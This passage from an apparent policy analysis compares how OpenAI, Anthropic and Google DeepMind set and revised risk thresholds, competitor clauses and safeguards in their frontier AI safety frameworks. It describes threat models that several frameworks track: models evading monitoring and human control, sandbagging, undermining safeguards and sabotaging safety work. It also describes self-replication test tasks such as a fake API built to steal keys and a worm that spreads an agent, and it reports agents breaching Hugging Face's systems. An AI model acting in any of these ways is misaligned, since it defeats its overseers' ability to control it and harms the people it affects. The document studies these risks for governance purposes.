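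OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 provides much better evidence of borrowing. Its treatment of harmful manipulation closely follows Google DeepMind's wording, as does part of its scale for loss of control. The highest tier of that scale describes a model with enough "situational awareness and stealth" that monitoring cannot reliably "detect or rule out" its evasion of "human control". All three phrases appear in the same order in Google DeepMind's Instrumental Reasoning Level 2. Legal requirements may explain why OpenAI covered loss of control, but they are less likely to explain why it used these phrases in this order.

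Google DeepMind had removed Level 2 from its framework almost six weeks earlier. OpenAI's staff probably drew on an older version of that framework, unless both companies drew on a third document.

### Early attention or weaker commitments

The argument for these tiers is that good tests take years to develop. If a developer waits to name a risk until it can set a sound threshold, its staff have less reason to start developing tests, and outsiders have no named risk to ask about in the meantime.

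Guessing at a threshold also has drawbacks. Anthropic withdrew its ASL-3 trigger for autonomous replication after about a year. In its policy's changelog, Anthropic explained that it had set the original trigger to have "some threshold" while it learned more about the threats. It might have avoided the reversal by placing autonomous replication in a research category instead.

A company can also use such a tier to loosen a commitment it has already made. Because the framework still lists the risk, readers may not notice that the rules for it are gone. This is a serious concern in OpenAI's case, because three of its five Research Categories cover risks that had full thresholds in the beta. Long-range autonomy and autonomous replication had been part of the "model autonomy" category, and nuclear and radiological threats had shared a scale with biological and chemical ones. The other two categories,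 sandbagging and undermining safeguards, were largely new, though the beta had included tests for deception in its persuasion category.

OpenAI's strongest case for keeping a risk in a research category is nuclear risk. The company argues that the expertise needed to build a working weapon is classified, that fissile material and special equipment are hard to get, and that nobody can fully study the risk outside a classified setting. If OpenAI cannot properly test for an ability, setting a precise threshold would commit it to a judgement it could not reliably make. OpenAI still trains its models to refuse high-risk questions about building weapons and tests those refusals.

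The argument is weaker for radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, so fissile material and ballistics are much less of an obstacle. OpenAI gives no separate reason for moving these weapons. Under the beta, a model that enabled someone with basic training to build such a weapon would have been rated High, and OpenAI could not have released it until safeguards brought the risk down to Medium. Under version 2, the potential response is to "heighten safeguards" in consultation with the US government, which is far less specific.

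Listing a risk as under research is still better than leaving it out. Anthropic's 2026 policy sets weapons thresholds only for chemical and biological weapons, and it has no research category for other weapons. Readers of OpenAI's framework can at least see that the company considers nuclear and radiological risks unresolved.

OpenAI's treatment of autonomous replication is harder to defend. The beta version of OpenAI's framework would have rated a model Critical if it could earn money online, rent servers and keep copies of itself running with minimal human instruction. OpenAI could not have developed that model further until safeguards lowered the risk. Version 2 has no such rule. Its listed response is to make autonomous replication a Tracked Category, but OpenAI does not specify what evidence would prompt this or what thresholds would then apply.

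OpenAI's new definition also excludes replication that relies on abilities in the existing Tracked Categories. That is reasonable for a model that spreads by hacking, since the cybersecurity thresholds may cover it, but a model that pays for its servers could fall outside all the binding thresholds.

All three companies loosened their treatment of this risk within about six months. Anthropic turned its replication threshold into a checkpoint in October 2024. Google DeepMind had an autonomy category in FSF 1.0, according to AGORA, but not in the February 2025 version. OpenAI followed in April 2025. The companies may have reached similar technical conclusions, or they may have been under similar pressure to avoid rules that could stop development. Their published reasons don't establish which. OpenAI said the threat model was immature, while Anthropic concluded that the level of ability it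 first chose was not dangerous enough.

None of the three companies set a deadline for its provisional categories or stated a test for moving a risk to full status, although either would address much of the objection.

### What happened to the entries by late 2026

In April 2026, Google DeepMind promoted one of its entries by using the description of Instrumental Reasoning Level 1 for its new Stealth and Situational Awareness level, which requires periodic risk assessments. It dropped Instrumental Reasoning Level 2 without a direct replacement. Level 2 had never had a safeguard, but it marked the point at which monitoring a model's reasoning would no longer be enough.

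Harmful manipulation is still exploratory in FSF 3.1, but Google DeepMind raised the security it recommends for this category to "level 2+", which adds protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. It made the same change for weapons and cyberattacks, so the exploratory label again made little difference.

By July 2026, Anthropic's RSP no longer contained the investigation list and had no threshold for cyber operations. The changelog does not mention what happened to the list's entry on cyber operations. Anthropic may have concluded that defensive uses made a threshold unnecessary, as it had suggested in 2024, but the policy contains no such finding. The timing is awkward because OpenAI was treating its GPT-5.6 models as High in cybersecurity that same month and announced in August that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. Anthropic can still cover cyberattacks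 in its Risk Reports, which must explain how the company chooses which catastrophic risks to assess.

OpenAI has not promoted or dropped any of the five research categories in its Preparedness Framework, which is still at version 2. In the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI says it will continue to research nuclear and radiological threats. That framework's tiers for loss of control cover several of the other abilities, including hiding flaws from reviewers and acquiring resources against active resistance. OpenAI also calls these tiers exploratory, except for those on self-improvement.

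After its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems and it could no longer rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, OpenAI began monitoring all use of Astra with tools. The monitors look for unauthorised access and attempts to defeat safeguards, among other things. OpenAI said it needed an approach that went beyond the current Preparedness Framework. The new monitoring addresses much of what OpenAI had set out to study under two Research Categories, long-range autonomy and undermining safeguards, but the company's announcement does not mention the categories.

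## Which dangers the frameworks cover

All three developers have covered biological weapons from the start, but the other dangers they cover have changed a good deal. By April 2025, each had a threshold for automated AI research and none had a binding one for autonomous replication. OpenAI dropped persuasion five months before Google DeepMind added a version of it.

### Automated AI research

If a model can do AI research, its developer may build more capable models faster, and the other dangers in the framework could arise before the safeguards are ready. Anthropic's RSP 1.0 tentatively listed autonomous AI research as one possible sign of an ASL-4 model. A model would meet this criterion if its weights would be a "massive boost" to a malicious AI programme.

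In December 2023, OpenAI became the first of the three to set rules for the danger of AI improving itself, as part of a broader category called model autonomy. Its beta framework rated a model High if it could complete open-ended machine-learning tasks that were a significant step towards self-improvement, and Critical if it could do AI research entirely on its own. OpenAI's example of such research was finding and confirming a way to make computing twice as efficient. It feared that a Critical model could set off an "intelligence explosion".

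Google DeepMind gave AI research its own category in May 2024, with one level for models that could accelerate the research and another for models that could automate it. It worried that malicious actors could use such a model to develop advanced AI themselves, a concern close to Anthropic's in 2023. Anthropic added a threshold for AI research in October 2024, and OpenAI made self-improvement a separate Tracked Category in April 2025.

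| Framework | Replacing or assisting researchers | Speeding up progress |
|---|---|---|
| FSF 1.0, May 2024 | Automates the whole research pipeline at a fraction of human labour costs | For example, triples the pace of algorithmic progress |
| RSP 2.0, October 2024 | Automates the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher | Two years of average progress in one |
| Preparedness Framework 2, April 2025 | High: as useful as a mid-career engineer assisting every researcher. Critical: a superhuman research scientist | Critical: a new model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |
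| FSF 3.0, September 2025 | Automates the work of "any team" at Google that improves AI capabilities, at comparable cost | Progress substantially faster than historical rates |
| RSP 3.4, July 2026 | Replaces all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost | Double the rate of progress, plausibly because of automation |

These yardsticks are hard to rank by difficulty. A mid-career engineer is more skilled than an entry-level researcher, but OpenAI asks only whether the model is as useful as having such an engineer as an assistant. A model could meet that standard by doing some tasks very quickly and failing at others. The commentary *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* similarly says that being this useful takes much less ability than doing the assistant's job. Google DeepMind's "any team" could mean either at least one team or every team.

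Anthropic has changed its threshold for automated AI research the most. In March 2025 it split the threshold in two, one for automating entry-level research and one for dramatically accelerating progress. In February 2026 the company was finding it hard to rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed the lower one. By July it had removed the entry-level threshold from the policy, and a model had to replace the entire research staff or double the rate of progress to meet the new standard. Anthropic concedes that it may be sensible to add earlier thresholds with lighter requirements. It has a separate threshold for misaligned models in high-stakes settings, which a model could cross long before it replaced the entire research staff.

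The measures of acceleration are just as hard to compare. In RSP 2.0, Anthropic estimated 35-fold annual growth in effective compute by multiplying three yearly gains: 4.2x from computing power, 2.8x from better algorithms and 3x from improvements after training. Two years of that growth in one year would be 35 times 35, which Anthropic rounded to about 1,000x.

Google DeepMind's tripling applies only to algorithms, so it can be less demanding than Anthropic's doubling. On Anthropic's figures, three years of algorithmic gains in one year come to about 22x. If the other two gains continue at their usual pace, the total is about 280x, well short of Anthropic's 1,000x. If improvements after training also count as algorithmic progress, the total is nearly 2,500x, and Google DeepMind's level is harder to reach.

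OpenAI's Critical threshold requires five times the 2024 pace of progress. Six months at that speed would produce two and a half years of progress at the 2024 rate, compared with one year at Anthropic's doubled pace. The forum post *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* estimates that about three years of progress could accumulate before the threshold triggers. It also objects that OpenAI defines neither a "generational improvement" nor "several months", and that self-improvement was the only tracked category in the GPT-5.5 system card with no external evaluators. It proposes instead a halt once models succeed half the time at tasks that take people two months.

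OpenAI calls the fivefold speed-up a lagging indicator and pairs it with a leading one, the superhuman research scientist. The leading indicator helps only if staff can recognise such a model in time, and the framework has no test for "superhuman". The High threshold has drawn less criticism. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* says this threshold is low enough, because models below it "aren't scary in this category".

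Anthropic wants its own threshold to mark the start of dramatic self-improvement, but admits that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". It revised the definition in April 2026 and again in July. The current version compares progress both with the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and with the fastest sustained rate it has seen without such help. Suppose a chip shortage would have halved the pace of progress, but AI tools restored it. The tools would have doubled the rate, yet Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed, because it would expect the trend to continue rather than accelerate.

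None of the three companies credits another for its thresholds on AI research and development. Google DeepMind was the first to cover both the automation and the acceleration of this work, and OpenAI and Anthropic later did the same. Anthropic was the first to measure a model against its own employees, describing a model that could "fully automate the work of" a researcher at Anthropic. By September 2025, Google DeepMind was using the same phrase about teams at Google.

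That may be borrowing, but a developer also has good reason to use its own staff as the benchmark, since it can watch them work. Google DeepMind adds that it does not expect outsiders to put significantly more effort into AI research than it does. It may therefore judge these levels partly from its own rate of progress, whereas for weapons it has to allow for attackers who try harder than its testers.

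### Persuasion and manipulation

Only OpenAI set thresholds for persuasion in its first framework. It rated models by how their persuasiveness compared with that of human work. A Low model was as persuasive as a poor-quality article, and a Medium one as persuasive as a typical opinion piece or a conversation with an average person. A High model would be as persuasive as a "country-wide change agent", and a Critical one could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. OpenAI reasoned that strong persuasion had been rare because it took a lot of human effort, and that a model could produce it at almost no cost.

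Anthropic declined to follow with a threshold for persuasion because it considered the capability too poorly understood, though it said in a footnote to RSP 2.0 that it was consulting experts. RSP 3.4 still has no such threshold. Anthropic's usage policy does prohibit using its models to spread misinformation.

In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework without making it a Research Category. It said the risks did not fit its criteria, which require severe harm, and that many needed solutions "at a systemic or societal level". It pointed to its work on standards for labelling the origin of content and its support for state laws in Florida and California. OpenAI would still ban the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigate influence operations.

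The change moved much of the work from before release to after it. In *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, Goldman and Kahn (2025) collected reactions from researchers. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, called the downgrade a mistake given how persuasive language models were becoming, and wondered whether OpenAI's motive was simply revenue. Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics, objected that persuasion could be "existentially dangerous" to children, people who know little about AI and people in authoritarian states. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology was concerned about the general pattern of companies giving a risk less priority just as their models approach it.

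An AI safety researcher from outside OpenAI defended the decision to handle persuasion through terms of service as reasonable. Persuasion is hard to test before release, and it is more ambiguous than help with a weapon because it can also do good. Researchers at Cornell and MIT, for instance, found that conversations with chatbots led people to question conspiracy theories.

This defence is a better argument for a different kind of threshold than for having none. OpenAI's old grades measured how persuasive a model was, regardless of what it argued for. The harmful manipulation threshold that Google DeepMind added in September 2025 also depends on the setting and the potential harm. A model reaches it if it can "systematically and substantially" change beliefs and behaviour in specified high-stakes settings, and if this could reasonably lead to additional harm on a severe scale.

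Flynn and colleagues say the addition puts Google DeepMind's own research on manipulation by generative AI into practice, and they do not mention OpenAI. The definition shares almost nothing with OpenAI's grades, so Google DeepMind probably did not borrow it. European law may have encouraged the addition, since reviews of the framework under FSF 3.0 will also consider "systemic risk", a term from the EU AI Act.

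Google DeepMind wrote that harm from manipulation develops relatively slowly and that society can defend itself, and used this to argue against very costly security. OpenAI also appealed to societal solutions, but used them to justify removing the risk from its framework altogether. Thirteen months later, OpenAI returned to the subject in its Frontier Governance Framework and described its risk tier in Google DeepMind's words.

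### Autonomous replication

Anthropic published the first threshold for autonomous replication, along with sample tasks. One task was to set up a fake version of Anthropic's API to steal customers' access keys, and another was to write a worm that would spread a language-model agent across a poorly protected network. Each attempt had a budget of about $1,000, roughly what Anthropic would pay an expert for eight hours. Anthropic acknowledged that the test was much easier than surviving in the real world because nobody would try to stop the model.

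Anthropic developed its replication tests with Paul Christiano and METR. OpenAI and Google DeepMind then included replication in their own first frameworks. Google DeepMind described the danger, much as OpenAI did, as a model that could acquire resources and run additional copies of itself on rented hardware. METR specialised in this danger and also advised Google DeepMind, so its influence explains the shared interest at least as well as copying from Anthropic does.

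Anthropic was also the first to demote replication, which it made a checkpoint in the same October 2024 revision that introduced the threshold for AI research. OpenAI made a similar change six months later, when it divided model autonomy into three parts. It promoted self-improvement to a Tracked Category because it saw a distinct danger of a rapid acceleration in AI capabilities that would be hard to track. The other two parts, replication and long-range autonomy, became Research Categories. Anthropic's revision may have influenced this division, but OpenAI gave its own reasons and does not credit Anthropic.

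*OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* accepts the division but objects to the demotion of self-replication. It cites RepliBench, a benchmark released around the same time, as evidence that models were close to being able to replicate themselves. It also argues that a developer cannot protect itself by guarding only against attacks it can describe in detail. The objection is somewhat persuasive, because a model that can run copies of itself outside its developer's control would be hard to stop, whatever it did next.

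Other parts of the frameworks still cover some of what the old thresholds covered. OpenAI's beta framework also rated a model Critical if it could break through the company's security and copy itself elsewhere, and a model with that ability might now cross a cybersecurity threshold. Google DeepMind notes that security against theft also protects against a model that tries to copy itself out of the company's systems.

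### Cyberattacks

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have had cyber thresholds since their first frameworks, whereas Anthropic has only ever listed cyber operations as a risk to investigate. Google DeepMind began with one level for models that could fully automate opportunistic attacks on poorly protected organisations, and another for models that enabled an amateur to carry out severe attacks, such as disrupting critical national infrastructure. By FSF 3.0 it had a single level, for models that give enough help with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale.

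OpenAI defines its cyberattack thresholds by what a model can do without human guidance. Since April 2025, a model has counted as High if it removes bottlenecks to cyberattacks, for example by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets. It counts as Critical if it can find unknown flaws and build working exploits for many well-protected critical systems, or if it can plan and carry out a novel attack given only a broad goal.

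*OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* calls these thresholds essentially unchanged from the beta, but one edit made Critical easier to reach. In the beta, a model had to find and exploit such flaws "across all software projects", which is nearly impossible to demonstrate. Version 2 requires this only for "many" hardened systems.

Astra met the revised threshold. OpenAI says the model can find and exploit unknown flaws "across many well-protected systems", given the right tools and access. It could still have been Critical under the beta, which also had the alternative test of carrying out a novel attack. Two days after that designation, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company released the model as GPT-6 Astra with significantly stronger protections. Such protections can add computing overhead, which Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging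 Face breach*, put at about 20% for OpenAI's new monitoring.

### The criteria OpenAI adapted from Meta

OpenAI justified its new list of dangers with five criteria that a risk must meet to become a Tracked Category. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* has four criteria and came out on 3 February 2025, ten weeks before OpenAI's revision. OpenAI credits Meta's framework in a footnote.

| Criterion | Meta | OpenAI |
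|---|---|---|
| Plausible | There is a causal pathway to the catastrophe, and testers can simulate at least one threat scenario along it | There is a causal pathway to severe harm "enabled by frontier AI" |
| Measurable | No separate criterion | Tests can closely track the potential for severe harm |
| Severe | "Catastrophic": large-scale, devastating and potentially irreversible effects | A plausible threat model would lead to severe harm |
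| Net new | Existing tools and resources cannot produce the outcome at that scale, by that actor or for that cost | Same test, using tools such as those of 2021 and no frontier AI |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | People feel the impact immediately, or it is inevitable because nobody can feasibly remedy it | Same test |

Three of the labels are identical, and OpenAI's definition of "net new" keeps the order of scale, actor and cost. This would be strong evidence of borrowing even without the footnote. It also shows how closely OpenAI can follow a text it uses, so the similar matches with Google DeepMind's passages on manipulation and loss of control look less like coincidence.

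OpenAI's changes are sensible. Meta requires a scenario that testers can simulate, and OpenAI made testability a separate criterion. Meta also compares a risk with "existing" tools but gives no year, so its baseline would rise as AI tools spread. OpenAI avoids this by fixing its baseline at 2021.

The last criterion is the most contentious. Suppose an AI system runs a campaign against vaccination that lowers uptake over five years, and thousands of people die. The risk would probably fail the test regardless of the death toll, because the harm is not immediate and health authorities could in principle reverse the fall in uptake.

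*OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* finds no technical ground for excluding persuasion other than this criterion. It accepts the criterion's purpose, since society can often deal with a harm after it begins. But it argues that persuasion could keep people from remedying the harm, because those a model had persuaded would see nothing to fix. A sufficiently persuasive model might even convince its evaluators that it was not persuasive.

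OpenAI seems to have applied its criteria more generously to self-improvement than to persuasion. It called the risk from self-improvement "potentially irremediable" and the consequences hard to predict, but did not name a specific way people would be harmed. Critics of the decision on persuasion could make an equally general case for that risk. A fair reply is that self-improvement would speed up AI progress and bring the other tracked dangers sooner, so it is easier to see how it could lead to severe harm.

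Meta may have contributed to OpenAI's cyber threshold as well. Meta's two cyber outcomes are the automated "end-to-end" compromise of a well-protected corporate network and the "automated discovery and reliable exploitation" of critical unknown flaws. OpenAI's High threshold has the same two parts, one of which is a model "automating the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant vulnerabilities". However, OpenAI's beta already combined exploits with end-to-end operations, and security specialists commonly speak of discovering and exploiting flaws. OpenAI may have taken a phrase from Meta, but its footnote credits Meta only for the criteria.

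Criteria similar to Meta's soon appeared in an industry report, the Frontier Model Forum's *Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (June 2025), which explains the choice of risks by features such as a "credible pathway to extreme harm" and impacts that could be "instantaneous or potentially irreversible". A developer that adopts these criteria now may have taken them from the forum without reading Meta's framework.

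The criteria alone do not determine which dangers a framework covers. Meta's original framework covered only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, while OpenAI used nearly the same criteria and also included self-improvement. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the successor to its 2025 document, adds loss of control. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework still addresses that danger mainly through its Research Categories.

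## Clauses that tie safeguards to competitors' conduct

A competitor clause lets a developer weaken its safeguards because of what other developers have released or done. A competitor's model can affect how much protection OpenAI requires, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind have made similar allowances. But a competitor's model cannot take a danger off OpenAI's list, because OpenAI's "net new" criterion compares each danger with the tools of 2021.

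### Anthropic's change of position

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP 1.0), published in September 2023, ruled out most comparisons with competitors. It allowed the company to move a model down a safety level if defences against biological or cyber attacks improved, or if dangerous information became more widely available, not counting information available through other companies' language models. Anthropic wrote that a catastrophic risk from those models would not make it acceptable for its own models to pose such a risk.

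Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy allowed one exception to its restrictions, for an "extreme emergency". Anthropic could imagine loosening the restrictions substantially if, for example, a rogue state was scaling so recklessly that it would probably cause an imminent global catastrophe. It would do so only if AI was useful in stopping the catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments. An ordinary competitor with poor safeguards would not have counted as an extreme emergency.

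Anthropic reversed its position thirteen months later, in footnote 18 of RSP 2.0. It wrote that it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and so posed a serious risk to the world. Its reasoning was that its own models would then add little to the risk. If it lowered its safeguards, Anthropic promised to acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and to invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government.

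Under the emergency exception, Anthropic would have loosened its rules because AI could help prevent a catastrophe, whereas under the footnote it would have lowered its safeguards because they no longer made much difference. The footnote also required no consultation with governments.

The reversal was partial because Anthropic still measured dangerous capabilities against the online resources available in 2023. A competitor's release could reduce the safeguards needed for an Anthropic model above a threshold, but it could not keep a model from crossing that threshold.

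The red-teaming test for those safeguards also used a relative standard, help that greatly increased attackers' abilities "relative to other available tools". Anthropic did not specify whether those tools included other companies' models. If they did, a poorly protected competitor would have made the test easier to pass, even without the footnote.

Readers could easily miss the change because Anthropic attached the footnote to a sentence about how it approves policy changes and left it out of the changelog's list of notable changes. The executive summary still described a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept risks acceptable. However, the footnote's position suggests that lowering the safeguards would probably have required a policy change, which the board had to approve and Anthropic had to publish before it took effect.

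### OpenAI's three conditions

In April 2025, OpenAI published a more detailed clause. It applies if another developer develops or releases a model with High or Critical capability and does not have comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may adjust the safeguards it requires in that area, on three conditions:

- OpenAI assesses that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
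- OpenAI publicly acknowledges the adjustment.
- OpenAI keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to validate this.

Suppose a competitor releases a model that can help novices make a known pathogen, and its only safeguard is a refusal that users can easily get around. OpenAI has an equally capable model but screens conversations, investigates suspicious accounts and reserves some answers for vetted scientists. The clause might let OpenAI give those answers to more users, as long as its remaining safeguards were stronger than the competitor's. OpenAI would have to announce the change.

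The trigger covers more cases than the reasoning supports. If a competitor has developed a dangerous model but not released it, attackers cannot yet use it instead of OpenAI's, unless they steal it. OpenAI would have to rely on the condition about overall risk to rule out an adjustment in that case.

Version 2 requires OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until the company has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI also does not explain whether the clause would let it lift that halt in response to a competitor's Critical model, or only weaken the safeguards that follow.

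OpenAI also has a less demanding way to take competitors into account. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether the safeguards for a release are sufficient, one factor it considers is "the baseline risk from other deployments". The group reviews other companies' models that have crossed the thresholds, along with any public evidence of their safeguards. OpenAI does not apply its three conditions to this review. This seems a larger gap than the clause itself, because the group could accept weaker safeguards on the grounds that a similar model was already available, and the public might never find out.

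OpenAI may have taken the idea of a competitor clause from Anthropic. Both companies describe another developer reaching a dangerous capability without similar safeguards, reason that their own safeguards would then achieve less, and promise a public acknowledgement. But OpenAI credits Anthropic only for the paired reports, and any company worried about competitors could think of such a clause independently.

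OpenAI added its own requirements to confirm the facts and to stay ahead of the competitor, and left out Anthropic's promise to argue for regulation. OpenAI says it wants to avoid a "race to the bottom", a phrase Anthropic had also used in 2023. The phrase is too common to be good evidence of borrowing, especially as the two companies used it to support different rules.

### Google DeepMind's comparisons with other models

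Google DeepMind compares itself with competitors as part of its ordinary decisions and has no separate exception based on their conduct. In FSF 2.0, published in February 2025, it presented some of its mitigations as recommendations for the whole industry. It argued that these would protect society only if all relevant developers provided similar protection, and warned that its own adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on what others did.

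In FSF 3.1, Google DeepMind repeats the argument without that warning, writing that certain mitigations lose much of their "social value" if developers do not apply them broadly. This claim is about how well the mitigations work and does not by itself lower any requirement.

Google DeepMind's rules for accepting risk, adopted by April 2026, go further. When the company decides whether its safeguards against misuse are good enough for an external release, it may consider the capabilities and mitigations of other publicly available models. If those models are similarly capable and have few mitigations, it reasons that its own release probably adds little risk. It may also accept less security than it recommends if its protection matches or exceeds what others apply to similar models.

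Google DeepMind does not list other public models among the factors in judging deployment safeguards for models that reach its thresholds for AI research or stealth. The list is not exhaustive, but the difference makes sense because a terrorist might switch to another company's model, whereas that model would not stop a misaligned model inside Google from causing harm. The comparison of security levels still applies to these thresholds.

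| | Anthropic, RSP 2.0 | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 | Google DeepMind, FSF 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Another developer passes a threshold, or soon will, without equivalent safeguards and poses a serious risk | Another developer develops or releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards | Similar public models have few mitigations, or similar models have no better security |
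| Proof | None specified | Rigorous confirmation, and an assessment that overall risk does not meaningfully rise | Part of the ordinary judgement on acceptable risk |
| Publicity | Acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including Anthropic's models | Acknowledge the adjustment and share evidence that safeguards are still stronger | None attached to the comparison |
| Floor | None | More protective than the other developer | No fixed floor, though matching others can justify lower security |

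OpenAI's clause has the strictest conditions. Google DeepMind's comparison with competitors' models is easier to use, because staff can make it in any release decision that involves a misuse threshold. The company still has to find the remaining risk acceptable, and a model at a Critical Capability Level still needs a safety case. However, outsiders may not learn how much the comparison affected the decision.

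### The marginal-risk argument

Marginal risk is the risk that one developer's model adds to the risk already present in the world. The argument for weakening safeguards on this basis has five premises:

1. Another developer has released a model with the same dangerous ability.
2. Its safeguards are weak enough that people who want to cause harm can use it.
3. Those people would use that model if they could not use the first developer's.
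4. Strong safeguards have costs, such as delayed releases and refusals of legitimate requests.
5. A developer should judge its safeguards by how much they reduce the world's total risk, and not by how dangerous its own model would be without them.

If all of these hold, the first developer's safeguards impose costs while preventing little harm, so it may weaken them.

Companies know much less about their competitors' models and safeguards than about their own, which makes it hard to establish whether another model is equally dangerous and poorly protected. A competitor's model might do well on public biology tests and still be little help in a laboratory. The evidence is clearest when a developer releases its model's weights, since anyone can then test the model directly.

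The argument depends mostly on whether attackers would switch models. Suppose two unsafe models each have a 2% chance of enabling a catastrophe. If the same attackers would succeed with either one, the risk with both available is still 2%. If the two risks are independent, the chance of avoiding a catastrophe is 0.98 × 0.98, or 96.04%, so the second model almost doubles the risk, to 3.96%.

The true total could easily be in between. If half of the catastrophes that the second model might enable would also have happened with the first, the second adds one percentage point and the total is 3%.

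Misuse risks from different developers' models probably come closer to overlapping fully, because determined attackers can switch models. But models have different knowledge and are vulnerable to different jailbreaks, so an attacker who fails with one may succeed with another. Someone might also combine two models for an attack that neither could have enabled alone.

Misalignment risks are closer to independent. If two companies each run a model that might sabotage their safety work, sabotage at one does not take the place of sabotage at the other. The risks could still be correlated, for example if similar training methods gave both models the same flaw. OpenAI's clause and Anthropic's 2024 footnote apply equally to thresholds for weapons and for AI research, although the argument is much weaker for AI research.

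The last premise is partly a moral one, and Anthropic rejected it in 2023 by treating each developer as responsible for the danger from its own models. The premise also causes a practical problem when attackers can switch freely between two unsafe models. Each developer can truthfully say that its model's marginal risk is zero, because the other model is available. But the total risk is still 2%, and the two developers could remove nearly all of it by acting together.

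The problem remains if the risks are independent. Five such models would create a total risk of about 9.6%, but making any one of them safe would lower it by only 1.8 percentage points. A developer that considers only its own contribution could underestimate the importance of a common standard.

Defenders of these clauses draw a different conclusion from the same problem. In RSP 3.0, Anthropic argues that if one developer pauses to add safeguards while others carry on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It says responsible developers would then lose their ability to do safety research, and the world could end up less safe. On this view, a developer that commits to safeguards regardless of what competitors do may lose influence while adding very little protection.

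There is also a case for stating the exception openly. Companies can revise their frameworks, so they may abandon a promise with no exceptions under strong competition. Conditions such as OpenAI's at least give outsiders something to check when a company weakens its safeguards.

The main objection is that OpenAI decides for itself whether an adjustment would meaningfully increase the overall risk, and a competitor's release gives it a commercial reason to decide that the adjustment would not. It also has a reason to assume that attackers will switch easily to the competitor's model and that the competitor's safeguards are poor.

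Anthropic's chief executive argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that when many actors can build powerful AI, how they build it "matters enormously". Whether someone can misuse a system to build a biological weapon, for example, depends on the safeguards its developers put in place and how they test them. This argument is in tension with strong versions of the marginal-risk case, because if a developer's safeguards matter that much, a competitor's failure to install its own should not make them nearly worthless. The two positions are easier to reconcile if good safeguards also influence competitors and lawmakers, as Anthropic hopes.

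### Whether safeguards could ratchet down

If the strength of safeguards could be measured by a single number, such as the hours a skilled red-teamer needs to get past them, Company A's might take 100 hours and Company B's 40. With no minimum, A could cite B to justify reducing its own to 30. B could then cite A to justify going down to 20, and the cuts could continue in this way. Anthropic's 2024 footnote set no minimum to prevent this.

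If both companies had OpenAI's floor, it would prevent this by stopping the decline at the level of the weakest developer. A could go down to 41 hours but no further, and B could not go down at all, because no competitor would be below it.

However, a new competitor could restart the decline. If Company C released an equally capable model whose safeguards took ten hours to break, Company A could weaken its own until they took 11. The clause keeps OpenAI from leading a race to the bottom, but OpenAI can still follow closely behind because it doesn't specify how much stronger its safeguards must be.

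The condition on overall risk could stop such a decline, but perhaps not if OpenAI assesses each step separately. Suppose total risk starts at 2% and four adjustments each add 0.3 percentage points. OpenAI might consider each increase too small to be meaningful, but together they would raise the risk to 3.2%. OpenAI avoids this problem in some of its capability thresholds by fixing the baseline at a past year. It could similarly compare every safeguard adjustment with the original requirements, but the clause does not require that.

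The floor can also require OpenAI to restore some of its safeguards if the competitor strengthens its own, because OpenAI's must remain stronger. Anthropic's footnote had no equivalent.

Real safeguards are harder to rank than this example suggests. One company might have better classifiers while another has stricter identity checks, and OpenAI would have to decide which set was "more protective". It would then have to show this publicly without revealing details that help attackers.

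### Anthropic's split between plans and recommendations

In RSP 3.0, Anthropic made competitors' conduct central to the policy and withdrew its earlier unilateral commitment to pause. Anthropic describes the previous policy as a commitment to reduce the risk from its models to acceptable levels whether or not other developers did the same, but that description omits the exception Anthropic wrote in 2024.

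Anthropic expects to carry out its own plans regardless of what other companies do. It promises to promote its more ambitious recommendations for the industry through its example, technical work and policy advocacy, but does not promise to follow them unilaterally. In RSP 3.4, the current version, the gap between the plans and the recommendations varies by type of danger.

| Danger | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation: a strong argument that | Does Anthropic expect to meet the recommendation? |
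|---|---|---|---|
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | Individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe | Yes, without a guarantee |
| Novel chemical and biological weapons | Extend those protections to more uses and advise policymakers | The same holds for better-resourced attackers | Not stated |
| Misaligned models in high-stakes settings | Report on the models, monitoring and overall risk | Models will not commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe substantially more likely | Yes, without a guarantee |
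| Automated AI research | Pursue ambitious security projects, log critical development work and assess alignment | The risk is contained even against leading states, malicious insiders and the models themselves | Not stated; expects to lead the industry in reducing risk |

The company's plans therefore match its recommendations most closely on dangers it already expects to manage. They are least certain for automated AI research, which could quickly bring on all the other dangers. This may be realistic, since perhaps no company could meet such a standard alone, but the policy then offers the least assurance where a failure could do the most damage.

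Appendix A adds commitments for three situations. Two of them depend on whether a model is "highly capable", which since RSP 3.4 has meant that it crosses the threshold for automated AI research.

- If Anthropic has such a model or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and deployment as needed until it has one or no longer believes it has a significant lead.
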